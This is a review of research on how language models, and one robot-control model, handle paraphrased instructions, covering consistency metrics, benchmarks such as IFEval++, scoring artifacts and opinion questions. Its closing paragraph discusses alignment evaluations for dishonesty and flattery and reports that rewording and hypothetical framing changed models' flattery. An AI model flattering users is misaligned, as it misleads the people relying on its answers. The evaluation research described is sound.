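In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to handle rewordings of the question while the task instruction stayed the same. This differs from the problems FLAN's templates address, because the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls as well as which task it performs.

Choi took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, two other tests of knowledge and common sense, and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi counted a version as reliably answered if the model was right in all eight orders, and kept only the questions with one or two reliably answered versions. This left about 10,300 of the 31,600 questions.

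The measure of consistency, XParaCon, starts from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the three versions of each question:

XParaCon = −log₂( (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ )

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation for question i and n is the number of questions. If the average standard deviation is 0.25, the score is 2, and each halving of that average adds 1. Like other measures of variation, the score can make a weak model look consistent. Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B for consistency in mathematics, 2.73 against 1.92, although its accuracy was only 34 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for Llama.

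Choi's training used no explicit penalty. The prompt told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer. The table shows accuracy and the average standard deviation implied by each XParaCon score, both in percentage points, before and after tuning.

| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, deviation | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, deviation |
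|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, most of all for Llama. The questions were also selected using Llama, so its starting point was poor by design. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points in accuracy, which Choi calls minor but acknowledges as a possible trade-off. Mistral instead became more accurate and less consistent.

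It isn't clear that training on paraphrases caused the improvements. The tuned models received the paraphrasing prompt during testing and the untuned models received an ordinary one, so the prompt alone may explain part of the difference. Choi didn't test an untuned model with the paraphrasing prompt, or a model tuned on the same questions without paraphrases. The same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so a tuned model could have learned the way those two models reword text.

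### Robots trained on one wording

A robotics study includes most of the controls that these experiments lack. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Its developers had tuned each version on ten instructions, with one fixed wording per task, and the standard benchmark uses the same ten. On one set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with the original wordings and 47.6 per cent with paraphrases.

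Li and colleagues first tried to fix this without training. They gave the model three paraphrases at every step and carried out the movement closest to the other two, a form of majority vote. Success rose only to 53.2 per cent. To explain this, they write the expected squared error of an average over K wordings as two parts:

error = ‖average of bₖ‖² + (average random variance) / K

Here bₖ is the model's systematic error under wording k. Adding wordings reduces the random error, but it reduces the systematic error only if the errors under different wordings cancel out. A model tuned on one wording tends to make similar errors under all the others. The majority labels in *Flip-Flop Consistency* have the same limitation.

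Training on paraphrases worked much better. Li and colleagues trained the model further on the same demonstrations of each task but reworded the instructions, and this method didn't need voting. The model then scored 2 points higher with a paraphrase than with the original wording. A control model given the same extra training with the original instructions still scored 32 points lower with a paraphrase. Training on paraphrases also helped with phrasings withheld from training and with a second, stronger robot model.

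They also checked that the model hadn't become stable by ignoring its instructions. When they gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, its success depended on having the right instruction as much as before. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in testing changed the task, but the original losses from paraphrasing were about the same when the team counted only the paraphrases that didn't.

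The gain was so large partly because the model started from a single wording per task, and every test used tasks it had already been trained on. Models tuned on P3 or Flan 2022 already have much of this benefit, so further paraphrases or a penalty would add less.

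## Recent models given reworded requests

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct learned to follow instructions almost entirely from instruction collections. Developers of recent chat models add several other kinds of training, so such a model's robustness to rewording would be only weak evidence that templates work.

### What open models now train on

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and methods in unusual detail. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes three stages of training after pretraining:

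- instruction tuning
- direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones

The instruction data include sets for mathematics, Python code and following precise instructions. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) adopted these practices for the OLMo 2 models and extended the reinforcement learning.

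For its Instruct model, *Olmo 3* (2025) adds training examples of calling software functions, science questions, and more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its developers replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones by GPT-4.1. They also started from a model they had already tuned to reason, which significantly improved performance.

Any FLAN examples in such a mixture are one source among many. Real users also phrase requests in many ways, so chat data could make a model more robust to rewording without any templates. To measure what templates contribute, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the two versions on reworded requests.

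Comparing a tuned model with the pretrained model it came from might show whether tuning as a whole helps, though it can't isolate the effect of templates either. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs in five model families and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 answers was right. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the pretrained Llama 3 70B solved 90.8 per cent without demonstrations and the tuned version solved about 58 per cent. With eight demonstrations, the scores were 95.4 and 91.5 per cent.

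Tuning may have made the model dependent on demonstrations, but this result could also come from how the two versions produced their 20 answers. The pretrained models started each answer with a different likely first token, while the tuned ones used random sampling, which may give less variety. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the pretrained models' method on the tuned ones.

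Their results on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, have another problem. The pretrained models did better in six of eight pairs, with the largest gaps for two 3-billion-parameter models, SmolLM and Llama. But the pretrained versions of these two have the same scores as each other in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

The tuned Llama 3 70B's score also fell from 59.8 to 22.2 per cent when Munjal and colleagues switched from a standard mathematics benchmark to altered problems. The alterations were meant to make the original solution methods fail, so they created new problems instead of rewording old ones, and none of these comparisons measures robustness to paraphrase.

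### Ten versions of each request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models could handle ten closely related versions of a request. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or an answer without commas. A language model then wrote nine new versions of each request, three of each kind below. The table condenses their example.

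| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. |
| Rephrased | Write a blog-style article on strategies for sleeping well; it should be at least 400 words long. |
| Extra requirement | The original request, plus an instruction to use plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. |
| Changed detail | The original request, with "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words". |

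If a request had no number or other detail to change, the model wrote a different task with the same requirement. When a version had an extra requirement, the scoring program still checked only the original requirements.

GPT-5-mini checked the new versions for errors, using a prompt that included the scoring program's code. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed requests, it caught all but three. Dong and colleagues also corrected some of IFEval's original requests, including one that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas. They named the new benchmark IFEval++.

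Their measure, reliable@k, counts a request as solved only if the model passes on all k versions:

reliable@k = 1 if all of y₁, …, yₖ pass, and 0 otherwise

Here yⱼ is the model's response to version j, and the reported score is the average over all requests. Suppose a model gets five requests in ten versions each and passes 45 of the 50 checks, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. Its reliable@10 is 80 per cent if all five failures are on versions of the same request, but zero if it fails once on each request.

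Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the best and worst of each group. The middle columns give reliable@4 for the original request and three versions of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With extra requirements | With changed details | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
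| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The smallest Qwen3 model had the largest drop, from 58.0 to 22.2, which Dong and colleagues give as 61.8 per cent. This drop combines all three kinds of change, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Llama 3.3 lost only 3 points when it also had to succeed on three rephrasings, but about 12 with either of the other kinds of change. An extra requirement makes a request harder even for a model that interprets every word correctly, and "around 450 words" is a stricter condition than "at least 400".

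Changing a detail of a request sometimes caused failures that difficulty can't explain. In a preliminary test of Qwen3-8B, raising a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many requests, although the new limit is slightly easier to meet.

The score also falls as k rises, whatever causes the failures. GPT-5 failed 4.1 per cent of the original requests. If it had failed each version at random at that rate, it would have passed all ten versions of only 66 per cent of requests. It scored 78.4 per cent, so its failures were concentrated on certain requests.

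To compare the effect of rewording with that of chance, Dong and colleagues also randomly sampled ten responses from each of four models to each original request. They counted a model as solving a request only if all ten of its responses passed.

| Model | One response | Same request ten times | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
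| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

For the three Qwen models, repeating the same request caused a drop more than half as large as changing it did. These models seem to only just satisfy many requests, so almost any disturbance makes them fail sometimes. The main test used no random sampling, but a small change in wording could have a similar effect on a borderline request.

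### Which models did better, and what helped

Newer models generally did better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1 on all ten versions, 14 points less than Llama 3.3 70B. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the improvement must have come from training. Larger models usually beat smaller ones, but Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on the original requests was an imperfect predictor of the score on all ten versions. Gemma 3 27B, for example, ranked 17th among the open models on the original requests but seventh on all ten versions.

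The size of the drop also depended on the requirement. Across six strong models, the average score for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7 for single versions to 38.7 for all ten, while the average for including a title fell only from 99.1 to 96.0.

To make models more reliable, Dong and colleagues then tried to predict when a model would fail on a particular wording, so that software could try another. Qwen3-8B's ratings of its own confidence scored 0.549 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.757, which is still too low to depend on.

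Training helped when the examples closely resembled the test. Qwen2.5 7B initially scored 34.8 on all ten versions. Further tuning on Alpaca's general instructions lowered that score slightly, while tuning on new variants of IFEval requests raised it above 45. The researchers removed only exact copies of test requests from the training data, so the gain may come from practice with the same underlying requests and may not carry over to others.

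Using more computation when answering also helped. Longer reasoning usually made models more reliable, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. The largest gains came from sampling several responses and keeping one that passed. With three samples per request, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 had with one (71.0). This method requires software that can recognise a good response, which is easy when checking a word count but not for most requests.

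A general reminder in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) did not help. Giving the model a persona there lowered reliability by up to 8.2 per cent.

### Paraphrases that change the form of the answer

A paraphrase can also change the form of a model's answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five compact models 150 requests of four types, each with five variants. When a request called for only a label or the letter of an option, the variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose, even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness. About 22 per cent of the replies contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng describe the other 78 per cent as outside the permitted answers. But compact models probably chose a wrong but permitted label at least some of the time, so the 78 per cent may include some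 ordinary mistakes.

The type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did. Some variants expanded on the request instead of just rewording it.

Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* measured the choice of label separately from the format of the reply. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and were asked to reply in JSON. Each reply had to contain a label, a supporting phrase copied from the article, and three shorter phrases. For four of the models, the table shows how often, in percent, they produced valid JSON under the original prompt and three paraphrases, and how often the label under a paraphrase matched the label under the original prompt.

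| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 91–93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 83–94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94–95 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20–35 |

Llama and Qwen could evidently still do the task when they failed to produce JSON. The other four models, like Mistral, mostly kept both the label and the format. But no model met every requirement for more than 51 per cent of articles under the original prompt.

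The paraphrases were not quite equivalent, which probably explains Qwen's failures. The original prompt and paraphrase 2 state that the three phrases must form a list, but paraphrases 1 and 3, the two on which Qwen did badly, leave out the word "list". In Maiti and Chowdhury's example, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list. The missing word doesn't explain Llama's results, since Llama had trouble with paraphrase 2 but not paraphrase 3.

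Wording isn't the main cause of Olmo's low agreement. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, Olmo gave the same label every time for only 34 per cent of the articles. They also limited replies to 150 tokens, which may have cut off some of Olmo's answers before the label appeared.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Rewording a prompt can lower a model's score without making its answers worse if the scoring program rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers have reported. They found the high reported sensitivity surprising because models are trained on varied prompts from collections such as FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions.

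They tested seven models with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. Where possible, they scored the answers both by a conventional method and by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each answer matched the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, this gave Gemma 2 scores from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the corresponding range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It is probably 1.7.)

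The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. These are the average rank correlations between pairs of templates for four open models, where 1 means that the templates rank the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Comparing probabilities | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the program and the judge both gave a correlation of 0.96, so a good scoring program can work as well as a judge. Munjal and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed scoring programs. The pretrained version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version on mathematics problems by 10.8 points under a standard program, but by only 0.8 points under one designed to verify mathematical answers.

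These results cast doubt on some of the largest gaps in earlier work, including gaps that researchers measured by comparing the probabilities of answer options. The most probable option may not be the one the model would choose if it wrote out an answer.

The objection explains much less of the variation on single questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Random sampling and rigid scoring are unlikely causes, because the models decoded deterministically and people did the marking. Hua and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which fairly describes the average scores but not individual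 answers.

The objection also doesn't explain the failures on IFEval++, where the user asked for a specific form of response. A 380-word post doesn't meet a 400-word minimum, no matter how lenient the judge is. The JSON failures are a mixed case because a person could still find the right label in the reply, but a program expecting JSON could not use it.

Using a language model as a judge doesn't remove all variation in quality either. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, Qwen-plus answer them, and Grok score the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between versions for instructions with higher average scores, and a straight line fitted to the data explained 70 per cent of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the pattern probably arises because scores that average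 near 100 can't vary much.

Their test is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrase. Only one of their five kinds of variant was an ordinary paraphrase. The others added irrelevant information, changed the style, made the request vaguer or introduced typing errors. A vaguer request may reasonably get a different answer. The judge's scores could also vary between equally good answers.

Rewordings meant as paraphrases often change the meaning. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people checked rewordings written by two language models and accepted between 33 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the model and the kind of change. An experimenter who doesn't check the paraphrases will count some reasonable changes in a model's answers as failures.

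### Opinions and alignment tests

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to measure consistency directly. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90 per cent of the answers to paraphrases matched the majority answer for the question.

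Since a model that nearly always says "Yes" would also score well, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between answers to the original questions and their paraphrases:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If a model answers "Yes" 90 per cent of the time and "No" otherwise, pₑ is 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.90 gives a kappa of only 0.44. Claude scored 0.67 and the other two about 0.64, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored 0.31.

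Some of the changed answers may be reasonable. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and its paraphrases ask, among other things, whether governments should abolish tuition fees and whether free access would be fair. A person could consistently say yes to one of these questions and no to another. Alhetelah and Ahmad had only one person check that the paraphrases were equivalent.

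The same difficulty affects alignment evaluations, which test for tendencies such as dishonesty or flattery. A researcher who uses only one wording of each scenario can't tell whether a model is dishonest in general or only with that wording. Rewording the scenarios helps, but the researcher also has to rerun the original wording to find out how much the results vary by chance. In exploratory tests in mid-2026, rewording usually changed models' flattery scores more than rerunning did. The direction of the change was mostly inconsistent, and the tests used only three scenarios for flattery. Presenting a scenario as hypothetical consistently increased flattery, but that changes the situation as well as the wording.
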